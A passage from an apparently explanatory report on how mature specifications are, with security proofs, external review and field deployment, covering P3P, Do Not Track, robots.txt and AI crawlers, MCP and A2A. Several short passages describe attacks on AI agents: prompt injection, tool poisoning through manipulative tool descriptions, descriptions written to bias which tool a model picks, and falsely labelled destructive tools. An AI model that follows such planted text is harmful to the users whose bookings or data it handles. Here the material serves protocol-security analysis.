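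The fix was to put a single unambiguous name for the intended server in the audience field. Lowe's correction, the OAuth mix-up fix and the defence against the cuckoo's token each similarly make a message identify a party that the recipient previously had to infer. A reviewer of an agent permission could start by checking whether it names the traveller, the agent and the booking tool, and whether each recipient has to verify those names.

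### What a proof leaves out

KRACK, which targets Wi-Fi, is the best-known attack on a protocol that researchers had proved secure. When a device joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms both parties' identities. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protection without contradicting either conclusion.

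After receiving the third message, the device sends the fourth and then installs the key. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point sends the third again. An attacker can block the fourth message deliberately, which makes the device install the same key a second time and reset the counter that keeps each packet's encryption different. Two packets, P1 and P2, then use the same scrambling sequence S:

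C1 = P1 ⊕ S and C2 = P2 ⊕ S, so C1 ⊕ C2 = P1 ⊕ P2.

The symbol ⊕ means combining two messages bit by bit, in a way that applying the same sequence twice cancels it out. An attacker who can guess P1, for example because it is a standard web request, can calculate P2 without learning the key.

The Stanford model covered agreeing on a key but not installing it, so it could not represent the same key being installed twice. Conformance testing would have marked Windows and iOS as faulty because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated third message, even though this protected them from the main form of the attack.

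FAPI 1 is a more recent example. Fett and colleagues proved a corrected version secure in 2019, using a model that included signed app statements, yet Jones lists FAPI 1 among the specifications that needed changes because of the audience flaw. The attack probably requires a login server with at least two addresses where apps identify themselves. The second address often comes from an extension that the IETF standardized only in 2021, so the 2019 model may not have included one. Würtele, one of the Stuttgart researchers, told idw, a German science news service, that his group's method had repeatedly found new attacks on protocols that others had already analysed with different models.

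A proof therefore covers only its threat model and the features that the analysts included. A threat model is broader if it lists what attackers can do instead of the attacks they might attempt. The FAPI 2.0 attacker model, which the OpenID Foundation (2025) published as a separate document, does this because a list of known attacks would miss new ones. Even so, the proof covers an attacker's power only if the model includes it. A proof that nobody can forge the Vienna traveller's permission, for example, wouldn't cover prompt injection.

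Anyone relying on a proof needs to know which version of the text it covers, which options and extensions it includes, and what it assumes the attacker can do. If these don't match the product, the proof may not apply. The OpenID Foundation seems to take this seriously. The Stuttgart researchers began a second analysis of OpenID Federation in April 2026 because the final specification differed from the draft they had examined.

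### What makes a review external?

External reviewers did not write the specification and do not answer to its authors, though in practice their independence is a matter of degree. The OpenID Foundation commissions the Stuttgart analyses, and two of the researchers who found the TLS 1.3 attack did part of the work as interns at Mozilla, whose staff were helping to write the protocol. Neither arrangement seems to have softened the results. The FAPI researchers published an attack they couldn't fix for most apps. Payment is less worrying if reviewers can publish unfavorable findings without the client's permission.

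Reviewers also need to know why the designers made each choice and which features they plan to add, which a public specification rarely explains. The TLS researchers found their attack because they knew about a feature that wasn't yet in the draft. OpenID Foundation's *OIDF receives security analysis of OpenID for Verifiable Presentations* describes a two-way exchange between researchers and working groups. Reviewers who work this closely with designers may gradually adopt their assumptions, so it makes sense to add a reviewer who works only from the published text.

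Objections should be public so that others can judge whether the authors dealt with them. The audience flaw justified a delay because immediate publication would have exposed banks that hadn't updated their systems, but the full timeline is now public.

Finally, somebody must be required to respond to what reviewers find. W3C's specialist privacy and security reviews are a formal gate. W3C also asks working groups to highlight each issue where they declined to make a change, with their reasons, and each reviewer they failed to satisfy. Without such a rule, authors can acknowledge a reviewer's finding and leave the flaw in place. The case of Dual_EC_DRBG showed that the person who decides whether a response is good enough should also be independent of the authors.

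### Can reviewers keep up with AI-assisted drafts?

Reviewers with these skills are scarce. The same group, Ralf Küsters and his colleagues, produced the analyses of OAuth, both versions of FAPI and OpenID Federation. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and AI has made it much easier to write one that looks complete. According to Salz and Bradner, every document in the IETF process must meet the IETF's rules on copyright and patents. Those rules also cover AI-written text, but a draft can meet them even if the person submitting it doesn't understand it.

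Suppose specialists can analyse 12 designs a year and would find 80% of the serious flaws in them. If authors propose 20 equally risky designs and the specialists choose at random, they will find 48% of all the serious flaws. If AI helps authors propose 120 designs and the specialists can still analyse only 12, that share falls to 8%.

It helps to choose carefully which changes to analyze formally. On the TLS mailing list, the IETF's *Proposal* for a formal analysis triage panel suggested that a rotating group of volunteers first judge whether a change needs a new analysis and how much work it would take. The length of a change is a poor guide to either, since a small addition may require a new security model while a large one may fit an existing proof. For agent specifications, a panel could set aside drafts that only rename fields and focus on those that introduce a new party or a new way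 to pass on authority.

AI can also review drafts. Its results against ciphers, and the error it exposed in a published security proof, suggest that it could find flaws in protocols too, though we can't tell from them how reliably. Suppose 30 of the 120 designs have a serious flaw, and an AI reviewer finds 18 of them but also reports flaws in 18 sound designs. If specialists have time to check only 12 of these 36 reports, they would confirm about six real flaws, compared with about three if they checked 12 drafts at random. Even a fairly unreliable AI reviewer would therefore be useful, but about 12 of its 18 correct reports would remain unchecked.

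That bottleneck is much smaller if each report includes an attack that a computer can replay. A reader can follow FDR's eight-event attack on Needham–Schroeder in a few minutes, and a program can check it almost immediately. A standards group could reasonably prioritize AI reports that include such a sequence, or code that works against a real implementation. AI could also take over some of the manual work of guiding tools like Tamarin. A bad hint wastes time but doesn't produce a false proof, because the tool checks each step.

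People would still have to compare the formal model with the specification, since KRACK went unnoticed because a flawless proof was about the wrong model. If the same AI model wrote the draft, built the formal model and reviewed the result, it could misread a requirement the same way each time. Using AI models from different developers reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Authors also have to be able to answer reviewers' questions. Someone who submits an AI-written design may not know why a field is there, and could remove one that the design's security depends on.

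## What does field deployment show about a rule that people may prefer to ignore?

Field deployment, meaning use in real systems by parties with their own interests, provides direct evidence of whether outsiders will adopt a specification and keep following it when that costs them money. Separate teams can implement the specification and experts can attack it before it has ordinary users, but neither exercise provides that evidence.

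### What a laboratory leaves out

A laboratory trial of the Vienna permission might involve five agents, ten booking tools and a few thousand invented trips. Real use could involve millions of trips, hotels with ten-year-old software and prices typed in by hand. A spending-limit check that takes a fraction of a second in the trial may take far longer when demand peaks on the first day of the school holidays.

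Even a carefully reviewed design can fail on unusual equipment. When browser makers tested drafts of TLS 1.3 on real networks, some connections failed because network equipment rejected messages that didn't look like TLS 1.2. The working group changed the opening messages to resemble the older version. Formal analyses of TLS 1.3 couldn't have found this problem because it was in other companies' products.

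Deployment also shows what the rule costs to follow. A hotel has to install the permission software, train its staff and deal with guests whose bookings fail. It may decide that the checks cost more than the disputes they prevent, and switch them off.

### Why some protocols spread

In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared the histories of protocols that spread and protocols that didn't. They call a protocol successful if it is widely deployed and meets its original goals. At the start, it mattered most that the protocol met a real need and that early adopters benefited before everyone else had joined. Protocols also succeeded more easily when the people who gained from the work were the ones who had to do it.

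One failure was multicast between networks, which sends one stream to many receivers without a separate copy for each. Every router on the path had to support it, and network operators paid for the changes even though applications got most of the benefit. Operators that charged by bandwidth could also lose income. Network address translation, which lets several devices share an internet address, spread easily because anyone could install it on their own. A permission for agents looks more like multicast in this respect, since the traveller gets most of the protection while the booking tool does most of the checking.

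Technical quality made little difference to a protocol's early success. WEP, the first encryption system for Wi-Fi, spread despite serious flaws because it was easy to install and there was no alternative. Address translation spread even though its specification was vague. Thaler and Aboba add that many successful protocols would fail the IESG's review today. Wide deployment is therefore good evidence that a protocol is useful to the people who install it, but weak evidence that its specification is clear or its design is secure.

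They also advise waiting perhaps five to ten years before judging that a protocol has failed. MCP, the leading tool protocol, was two years old at the end of 2026, and most agent permission formats are younger.

### When breaking the rule pays

A program that breaks a message format usually harms its owner. If a booking tool sends prices in a form that no agent can read, it loses bookings, and its developers will want to fix the mistake. But breaking a governance rule often benefits the owner. For example, a booking tool that ignores the traveller's spending limit can sell a more expensive room.

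A simple model of the choice is that a self-interested company follows a rule if

B + qL > C,

where B is what it would lose immediately by breaking the rule, q is the chance that someone catches and punishes it, L is the size of the penalty, and C is the cost of following the rule. For a message format, B is the whole business that depends on the connection, so nobody needs to enforce anything. For many governance rules B is close to zero. If compliance costs a company 2 million euros a year and the fine is 10 million, the chance of a fine has to exceed 20% a year. Companies also care about their reputation and may follow a rule because they think it is right, but a specification that relies on this should say so.

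Sometimes another party can give people more reason to follow a rule. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, spread partly because browsers began to reject certificates without proof of logging.

A field report needs to distinguish adoption, compliance and effect, because companies can install a rule but not follow it, and even when they do follow it, it may not help anyone.

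| | Question | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Who has put the specification into use? | Count the parties that send a signal and, separately, those that have built software to act on it | A high count on one side only |
| Compliance | Do they do what the rule requires? | Change the signal and compare their behaviour before and after | Parties that hide their identity or behave well only when watched |
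| Effect | Does the harm become rarer? | Compare what happens to similar people with and without the rule | Harm that moves somewhere the study doesn't look |

Adoption is the easiest of the three to count, and the announcements about agent protocols mostly report that.

### P3P: false statements that worked

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) became a W3C Recommendation in 2002. It let a website describe its privacy practices in a form that a browser could compare with the user's preferences. A short version, the compact policy, used codes of three or four letters to describe what the site did with cookies, the small files that let sites recognise a returning visitor. Internet Explorer gave websites a strong reason to adopt compact policies, because by default it rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they came without one.

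In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 (34%). Of the 100 most-visited sites, 48 had a compact policy, and 21 of those contained errors. The P3P specification required a full policy to accompany each compact one, but only 21% of the sites had one.

The sample wasn't random, and domains that hosted many sites raised the error rate, which was 24% when counted by domain. But the researchers' program looked only for invalid, missing or contradictory codes, so it couldn't detect a well-formed policy that was untrue.

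Some errors were typing mistakes, but most seem to have come from sites that wanted to keep their cookies. Internet Explorer checked for unacceptable combinations of codes, but not for meaningless or missing ones. A site that honestly described intrusive tracking could therefore lose its cookies, while Amazon's entire policy, "AMZN", passed. Facebook's policy in 2009 was "HONK". About 98% of the faulty policies allowed cookies through at the default setting.

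Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid three-code policy as a workaround for a problem with its browser, and Leon and colleagues found that policy 2,756 times. Another 4,360 sites used a policy from a technical blog. That policy contained no formal errors and would have passed a conformance test. The researchers examined 30 of the sites using the blog's policy by hand. They could find no privacy policy on half of them, and none of the other 15 had one that properly matched the codes.

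In terms of the model, Internet Explorer penalized sites for having no policy but not for having a false one. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding. By 2010, however, the US Federal Trade Commission had taken no action over a deceptive machine-readable policy, so q was close to zero. P3P had the approval of a standards body and the backing of a dominant browser and tens of thousands of sites, but users still couldn't rely on the information it provided.

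### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a browser setting for users who didn't want companies to follow them across the web. When a user turned it on, the browser added "DNT: 1" to its requests. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines this signal and a way for sites to respond to it. The signal could not stop a site from tracking the user, and advertising companies stood to lose money if they complied.

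Websites had an argument for ignoring the Do Not Track signal. Microsoft turned it on in the express setup for Internet Explorer 10, so a site couldn't tell whether the user had chosen to send it. According to PPC Land, in September 2012 Roy Fielding, who co-edited the specification, changed the widely used Apache web server to ignore the signal from that browser. The change lasted about a month, but Microsoft kept its default until April 2015.

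The specification reached Candidate Recommendation in 2015 and again in 2017. The working group closed in January 2019. Its notice, quoted by LWN, cites insufficient deployment and no sign of planned support from browsers, third parties or "the ecosystem at large". The major browsers had offered the setting for years by then, so a count of browsers would have shown wide adoption, but the companies that were supposed to act on the signal had not adopted it. Apple removed the setting from Safari that March, arguing that an unusual value could help trackers tell one browser from another, which means the signal may have done those users more harm than good.

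W3C's requirement for implementation experience worked in this case, because it stopped a specification from becoming a Recommendation when it had little support from its intended recipients. The requirement hadn't protected P3P's users, because P3P was used dishonestly after it was approved.

A group of privacy organisations, publishers and browser makers launched Global Privacy Control (GPC) in 2020. It is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests. The important difference is that California's privacy rules require covered businesses to treat the GPC signal as a valid request not to sell or share the user's personal data.

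In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle accusations by California's attorney general that it had ignored Global Privacy Control (GPC) signals, among other violations. In 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Tractor Supply, a chain of farm-supply shops, $1.35 million, partly for the same failure. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer a setting for sending such a signal.

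The comparison suggests that a legal penalty can make companies honor a signal when a technical specification alone couldn't, though GPC's narrower meaning may also have helped, because it makes a violation easier to prove than under Do Not Track. The two penalties don't show how many companies comply. To measure that, a tester could visit the same sites with the signal on and off and check whether each site records an opt-out and stops sending data to advertisers. The effect on privacy is harder to measure, because a company that stops selling one kind of data may get a similar profile of the user from elsewhere.

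### robots.txt after the incentives changed

In 1994, crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, were overwhelming Martijn Koster's website. He proposed that site owners publish a file, robots.txt, listing the parts of the site crawlers should avoid. *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Illyes) describes it as a de facto standard for over 20 years. In 2022, the IETF approved it as a Proposed Standard, RFC 9309. That document, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), added precise definitions and rules for handling errors.

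Robots.txt enforces nothing, but search engines had good reasons to respect it. They needed access to websites, and the websites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. A company that collects text to train an AI model may send no visitors in return, and it can't use the pages it skips. Robots.txt was deployed successfully for decades, but mostly among parties with different incentives from the ones it now has to restrain. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging agents for access to websites, describes robots.txt as a preference signal that people expect to function as a licensing system.

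#### How many sites use it against AI crawlers?

According to the studies that *terms.txt* reviews, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in some widely used training collections in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5% of that text, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites and retrieved a robots.txt file from 6,368. Of these, 16.8% blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and 6.7% blocked the company's search crawler.

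AnswerIndex originally reported 25.2% for GPTBot, counting 715 sites that refused requests for their robots.txt file as blocking every crawler. Under RFC 9309, a crawler may treat such a refusal as if the site had no restrictions. This might surprise a site owner who blocks access to everything, including robots.txt. The correction also shows that misreading one error-handling rule can badly distort a survey of adoption.

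#### Do the crawlers obey?

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured compliance by changing the robots.txt file on live websites. It compared a file that allowed everything with three stricter ones. The first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second restricted them to certain pages, and the third told most of them to stay out.

The comparison with the permissive file is essential because a crawler that visits one page a day "complies" with a 30-second delay even if it never reads robots.txt. If 90% of visits respect the delay after the change, but 85% already did before it, the rule can account for only about five percentage points.

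*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of startup websites' robots.txt files, cites an experiment in which compliance with robots.txt varied by category of bot. Experiments like this identify crawlers by their declared names, so they can miss the worst behaviour. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that the AI search company Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare found undeclared crawlers that kept changing networks. A study that counted only the declared crawler could have recorded perfect compliance.

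Companies can also argue that the rule doesn't apply to them. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reports data showing that ChatGPT's page-fetching program reaches sites that disallow it. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply because a user asked for the page. This argument is reasonable, since nobody expects a person's browser to consult robots.txt. But if the Vienna traveller's agent reads 200 hotel pages to compare prices, it puts much the same load on the hotels' servers as a crawler would. A specification for agents would need to settle whether such an agent counts as a browser or a crawler before anyone could measure compliance.

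The effect of robots.txt is the hardest to establish. A newspaper can block every training crawler and still find its articles in a model's training data, because other sites have copied them. Publishers trying to keep out commercial AI crawlers may also unintentionally shut out archives and researchers, according to research cited in *terms.txt*.

### Where the IETF's AI Preferences work stands

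The IETF's AI Preferences group wants to let publishers state their preferences to every company's crawler at once. One of its two main drafts defines the vocabulary, and the other defines how to attach preferences to content, for example through robots.txt. A hotel that welcomes search engines but objects to AI training could write "search=y, train-ai=n".

Agreement has been slow. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* records that the group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026. A summary of its November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025) describes the group as "back to square one" after a failed last call. Minutes from March (IETF, 2026) show that the group had removed many of the disputed terms but made little progress between meetings.

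The August draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines only two uses, AI training and search, and notes that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. It also states that "Preferences are not a security mechanism", so even a finished standard would provide no evidence of compliance.

In October, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a simpler opt-out from AI training. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes that publishers put a special name in robots.txt where they would normally name a crawler. The rules under that name apply to AI training by everyone. Many crawlers can already read files in this form, an advantage that Thaler and Aboba found so important for early adoption.

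The proposal is only one person's Internet-Draft, but Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that this may hardly matter. If the four companies keep their promise to support it by 2027, it could become a de facto standard, and early deployment could make it hard to replace. Cooper also notes that the proposal has no equivalent preference for search, even though two of its backers run almost the entire web search market. Cooper adds that the industry's attention has moved from training to how AI systems use content when they answer questions. The working group is still arguing about that kind of use.

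Publishers may have to act to keep their existing protection. Sites that rely on two older signals will lose their opt-out at Microsoft on 1 March 2027 unless they switch, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

Companies face some outside pressure to comply. Cooper explains that those that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to respecting machine-readable preferences. But compliance will be much harder to check than for robots.txt. A publisher can see in its server records that a crawler fetched a page, but not whether the company later used it for search, training or both. One partial test is to publish an invented fact on a page that permits search but not training, and later ask the company's models about it with web access switched off. A correct answer would be strong evidence of a violation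 if the fact appeared nowhere else, but a wrong answer would prove little because models don't retain everything in their training data.

### How much do 3,000 clean sessions prove?

Supporters of a specification may report that it has run for months without a failure. Suppose operators have recorded n = 3,000 booking sessions, and in none of them did an agent exceed the traveller's limit. If each session fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

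(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n = 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

If the true failure rate were 0.1% or higher, 3,000 sessions without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time. That is useful evidence, but a service handling a million bookings a day could still have 1,000 failures a day at that rate. The operators would need about 3 million sessions without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

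The calculation also assumes that the operators notice every failure. If they notice only one in five, the bound rises to 3/(0.2 × 3,000), or 0.5%. It also assumes that the sessions are independent. If the 3,000 sessions came from 30 travellers, and each traveller's setup either always works or always fails, there were only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10%.

More sessions can fix those problems, but they don't help much against an attacker, because the bound applies to sessions drawn from the same mixture as the ones in the record. Suppose the limit fails only when a hotel issues a refund in a different currency at the exact moment the agent makes a new booking. If this happens by chance in one session in a million, 3,000 ordinary sessions have a 99.7% chance of containing no failures. A dishonest hotel that discovers the flaw can create those conditions deliberately and make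 the limit fail in every session it chooses.

Early deployment is particularly weak evidence here. Thaler and Aboba observe that attackers often ignore a protocol until enough people use it to make it a worthwhile target. The first 3,000 sessions may be clean because nobody had yet tried to steal anything.

Operators can include attacks in the trial, but the result covers only the attacks they tried. If one piece of hidden text fails to mislead an agent in 3,000 independent attempts, its success rate against that version of the agent is probably below 0.1%, but a differently worded text might work the first time.

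## Which maturity criteria carry over to tool protocols?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has more users than most specifications do when they reach a standards body. In December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers. MCP is weaker on the other criteria, particularly stability and independent implementation.

### Booking a hotel through MCP

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as the Vienna traveller's booking tool. A client is the part of an AI application that talks to servers. The AI model works behind the client and never contacts the server directly. A hotel booking goes like this:

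1. The client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a list. Each entry has a name, such as "book_hotel", a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which defines the inputs in a form that a program can check.
3. The client gives the list to the model along with the traveller's message. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends the server a call with the tool's name, the hotel, the dates and the price of 220 euros.
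5. The server makes the booking and returns a result or an error. The client passes this to the model, which decides what to do next.

A tester can inspect every message between the client and the server. But the model chooses tools inside the AI application, and MCP doesn't prescribe how.

In earlier versions, the client and server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and features. A web server could then issue a session identifier, which the client repeated in every request. Large services spread requests over many copies of a server, so sessions were awkward because every copy had to know about them. The version dated 28 July 2026 is stateless, so a server can answer each request without remembering earlier ones, and it replaces the handshake with direct discovery. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls it "a break with the standard we've known until now".

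Authorization is optional in MCP, but a server on the web can require it. If a client sends a request without a token, the server refuses it and directs the client to the login system. The user logs in there and approves the access, and the client attaches the resulting token to its later requests. The server must check that the login system issued the token for that server. A server running on the user's own computer normally takes its passwords or keys from local settings instead.

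### Who can change MCP and A2A

The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts MCP. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, but a maintainer has to sponsor the proposal, and a small group of core maintainers decides on it. Under the guidelines the project published in 2025, a proposal needs a prototype before the maintainers accept it and a finished reference implementation before it becomes final.

Requiring one implementation is stricter than the IETF's entry level, which usually requires no code. It is much weaker than the test for an Internet Standard, because a single implementation is enough and the people who wrote the proposal can build it. The 2025 guidelines didn't require a matching conformance test either, although the project has a conformance suite and grades its official libraries partly on how much of the suite they pass. The core maintainers also judge whether an objection to their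 own protocol has been answered well enough, a decision the IESG would make at the IETF.

MCP would have trouble meeting the IETF's requirement for a stable text with settled design choices. It had five dated versions in 21 months, and three of the first four lasted less than the six months that a Proposed Standard must wait before promotion. The March 2025 version let clients send several requests in one batch, and the June version removed that feature. Sessions lasted longer but have now been removed too. Removing features that cause trouble is sensible, and the IETF's rule against unused complexity is meant to encourage it. But these changes also mean that a test report on MCP is of little use unless it gives the version.

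Agent2Agent (A2A) works one level up, between agents. Each agent publishes a file that describes what it can do, and other agents read the file and send that agent tasks. The Vienna traveller's agent could ask a hotel chain's agent to find a room, answer its question about breakfast, and receive an offer when the task is complete. Neither agent sees the other's plans or tools, a principle the project calls "opaque execution".

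According to *A2A 프로토콜* (2026), an introduction on a Korean developer forum, Google developed A2A and donated it to the Linux Foundation. The technical steering committee has representatives from eight organisations: AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM Research, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. It includes no hotels or consumer groups. The specification went from version 0.1.0 in 2025 to 1.0.0 in March 2026, and version 1.0.1 then corrected errors in the text. The correction is a good sign, because people tend to find errors in a specification by reading it closely.

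### Thousands of servers, ten official libraries

Developers rarely implement MCP from the specification. It is much quicker to install one of the project's official libraries, which format the messages and handle errors, and write only the tool itself. Like the browsers that all used SQLite, servers that share a library provide only one interpretation of the protocol.

Counting libraries is therefore more useful than counting servers. MCP has official libraries in about ten programming languages, and different companies help maintain several of them, including Microsoft for C#, Google for Go and JetBrains for Kotlin. Testing every client library against every server library would cover about 100 combinations. A2A has official libraries in six languages, so it would have 36. A published matrix of the results, like the ones for QUIC, would be better evidence of how clear the specification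 is than any number of servers.

MCP's official libraries are only partly independent of each other, even when they are in different languages, because their developers belong to the same project. Some outside teams have written their own libraries. The best known is probably mcp-go, which developers were using before there was an official Go library. MCP's basic tool calls could therefore very likely meet the requirement for two independent implementations. The newer and optional parts are less likely to meet it, because fewer teams have had a reason to build them.

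Useful evidence for a standards body would be a table with a row for each feature and a column for each library, showing who wrote the code and whether they had looked at another library's code. Without such a table, an announcement that "thousands of implementations" support a protocol should count only as evidence of demand.

### What surveys of public servers found

In 2025, Mohammed Mehedi Hasan and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada scanned 1,899 open-source MCP servers. They found ordinary security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them, and 5.5% showed signs of "tool poisoning", an MCP-specific problem in which a tool's description contains text that could manipulate the model. The results come from automated scanners, which raise false alarms and miss real problems, and companies may not run the open-source code posted on a public site. But only three of the eight kinds of vulnerability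 they found overlapped with those of traditional software, so a conventional security check would probably leave gaps.

The security company Knostic searched the internet the same year and found 1,862 exposed MCP servers. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring a login. These servers may still have followed the specification, because authorization is optional, so a conformance test could pass every one of them. Some probably offered harmless public information, while others may have given strangers access to a company's internal systems, and the protocol's rules don't distinguish between the two.

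Another security company, Astrix, looked at more than 5,200 open-source servers and reported that 53% relied on long-lived keys and only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard that MCP's authorization rules build on. Those rules exempt servers that run locally, so the 8.5% isn't a compliance rate. Both companies sell products for this problem, which gives them a reason to emphasise it, but their counts are plausible.

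None of these surveys measured conformance. To do that, a tester would have to send each server a fixed set of valid and invalid requests and check the replies against the version of the specification that the server supports. Publishing the results by library as well as by server would help show where the failures come from. If 900 of 1,000 failures come from one library, a single correction could fix most of them, and the specification may be fine.

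#### How outsiders changed the authorization rules

MCP added authorization in March 2025. Under the first rules, an MCP server could both issue and accept tokens. Every company offering a tool might have had to run its own login system, which is hard to do securely and unnecessary for a company that already has one.

OAuth specialists objected within days. Aaron Parecki, an editor of the OAuth 2.1 draft, argued that an MCP server should only accept tokens and leave issuing them to a separate system. The June version made this change and also required clients to name the server each token was for, so that a malicious server couldn't reuse a traveller's token elsewhere. This requirement is the same kind of repair as those for Needham–Schroeder and the OAuth "audience" flaw.

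The correction took 12 weeks, compared with 20 months for the audience flaw. MCP had an advantage because one project controlled the text and few companies had built on the March rules. An equally serious error in 2027 would affect far more products. The episode is good evidence for external review, but also for holding it earlier, because OAuth experts could see the problem by reading the draft and no field experience was needed to find it.

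### Identical messages, different bookings

Even with perfect libraries and a thorough conformance suite, the model's choice of tool would remain untested. Suppose the booking tool has one cancellation operation, described as "Cancels a trip. Add item numbers to cancel only part of it." The schema requires a trip number and allows a list of items.

The traveller writes "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". Two travel apps, each with a different AI model, fetch identical tool lists. The first model sends the trip number and the hotel's item number. The second overlooks the sentence about items and sends only the trip number, so the server cancels the flight too. Both requests fit the schema, the server handles both correctly, and both clients conform to MCP.

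The apps can also differ in what they do with a reply. If the server answers that the cancellation will cost 40 euros, one app may accept the charge and the other may ask the traveller first. Under MCP's rules, there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a tool call, but SHOULD allows exceptions. An interoperability test would record a successful exchange either way.

Correcting the specification once is enough to fix an ambiguous price format, because every later program will follow the new text. A single correction can't fix unclear tool descriptions, because each tool's developers write their own, usually long after the protocol is finished, and there may be thousands of developers. Even a clear description doesn't guarantee the result, because a model may follow it in 97 attempts out of 100.

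Many tool descriptions are also unclear. In 2026, Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers and found at least one weakness in 97% of the descriptions. More than half didn't state the tool's purpose clearly. AI models did the grading, so the 97% depends on how strict their instructions were. Fuller descriptions raised the share of tasks that agents completed by a median of about six percentage points, but the agents needed about two-thirds more steps, and the results got worse in one case in six. A standards body therefore can't solve the problem by requiring longer descriptions.

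Sellers may also write tool descriptions to win business. In a 2025 experiment by Kazem Faghih and colleagues, some models chose a tool more than ten times as often after the researchers changed only its description. A booking service that calls itself the most reliable choice for Vienna could gain customers this way without sending any invalid messages.

#### Testing the part that the protocol leaves open

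Testers can measure these differences, but the result will be a rate instead of a pass or a fail. They could give each app the same 100 cancellation requests and count how many trips end up as the traveller asked. Suppose the first app gets 95 right and the second 80. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/100) ≈ 0.046,

so the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 15 percentage points runs from about 6 to 24. A hundred requests are enough to show that the apps differ, though not to show by how much. The result would apply only to those models, those descriptions and that mix of requests, and either company could replace its model the following week.

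Giving the model less to interpret is often easier. If the schema had required the list of items, the server would have rejected the second app's request and the traveller would still have the flight. Separate tools for cancelling hotels and flights would also help. Protocol authors can encourage such designs, and conformance tests can check for them.

MCP also lets a server label a tool as read-only or potentially destructive. A client could use these labels to decide when to ask the traveller for confirmation. But clients aren't supposed to trust the labels unless they trust the server, because a dishonest server can label a destructive tool as harmless. Browsers shouldn't have trusted P3P policies for the same reason.

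### The IETF meeting of 23 July 2026

On 23 July, participants at an IETF meeting in Vienna discussed whether to form a working group on agent communication, called agentproto. The group would write a standard for long-lived sessions between agents and tools, a framework showing how the protocols fit together, and supporting documents on use cases and gaps. IETF's slides, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), place MCP and A2A above the proposed work, in a layer marked "out of scope".

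Six months earlier, Raggett (2026) told a W3C mailing list that a draft charter also included a protocol for agents to collaborate on tasks, which A2A already provides. The July charter no longer listed the collaboration protocol as a separate deliverable.

IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) reports that the chairs took eight non-binding shows of hands. One of the chairs used an AI agent to compile the draft minutes from human notes, the chat and the slides.

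| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
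| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Only 19% of respondents thought the scope was correct, yet 73% wanted a group with a charter based on it. These results are compatible if people expected to fix the charter later. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, also warned against confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete", since some who voted no may have wanted a larger scope and others a smaller one.

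The chairs added the question about implementation during the session. It drew 110 answers, and the question about drafts drew 194. More than three times as many people were willing to write or review documents as to build what they describe. Some of the difference is natural, because many people who attend IETF meetings don't write software, and nobody could promise to implement a protocol that didn't exist yet. Two independent implementations would be enough for an Internet Standard, so the 42 people who volunteered to implement could easily be sufficient, though ten engineers from one company would probably produce only one implementation.

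There was little running code to judge. The meeting request, which the IETF approved in June, listed MCP, A2A and a framework called AGNTCY as existing protocols, but it named only one open-source project that implements the proposed work, Alibaba's open-agent-auth.

#### The case for acting now

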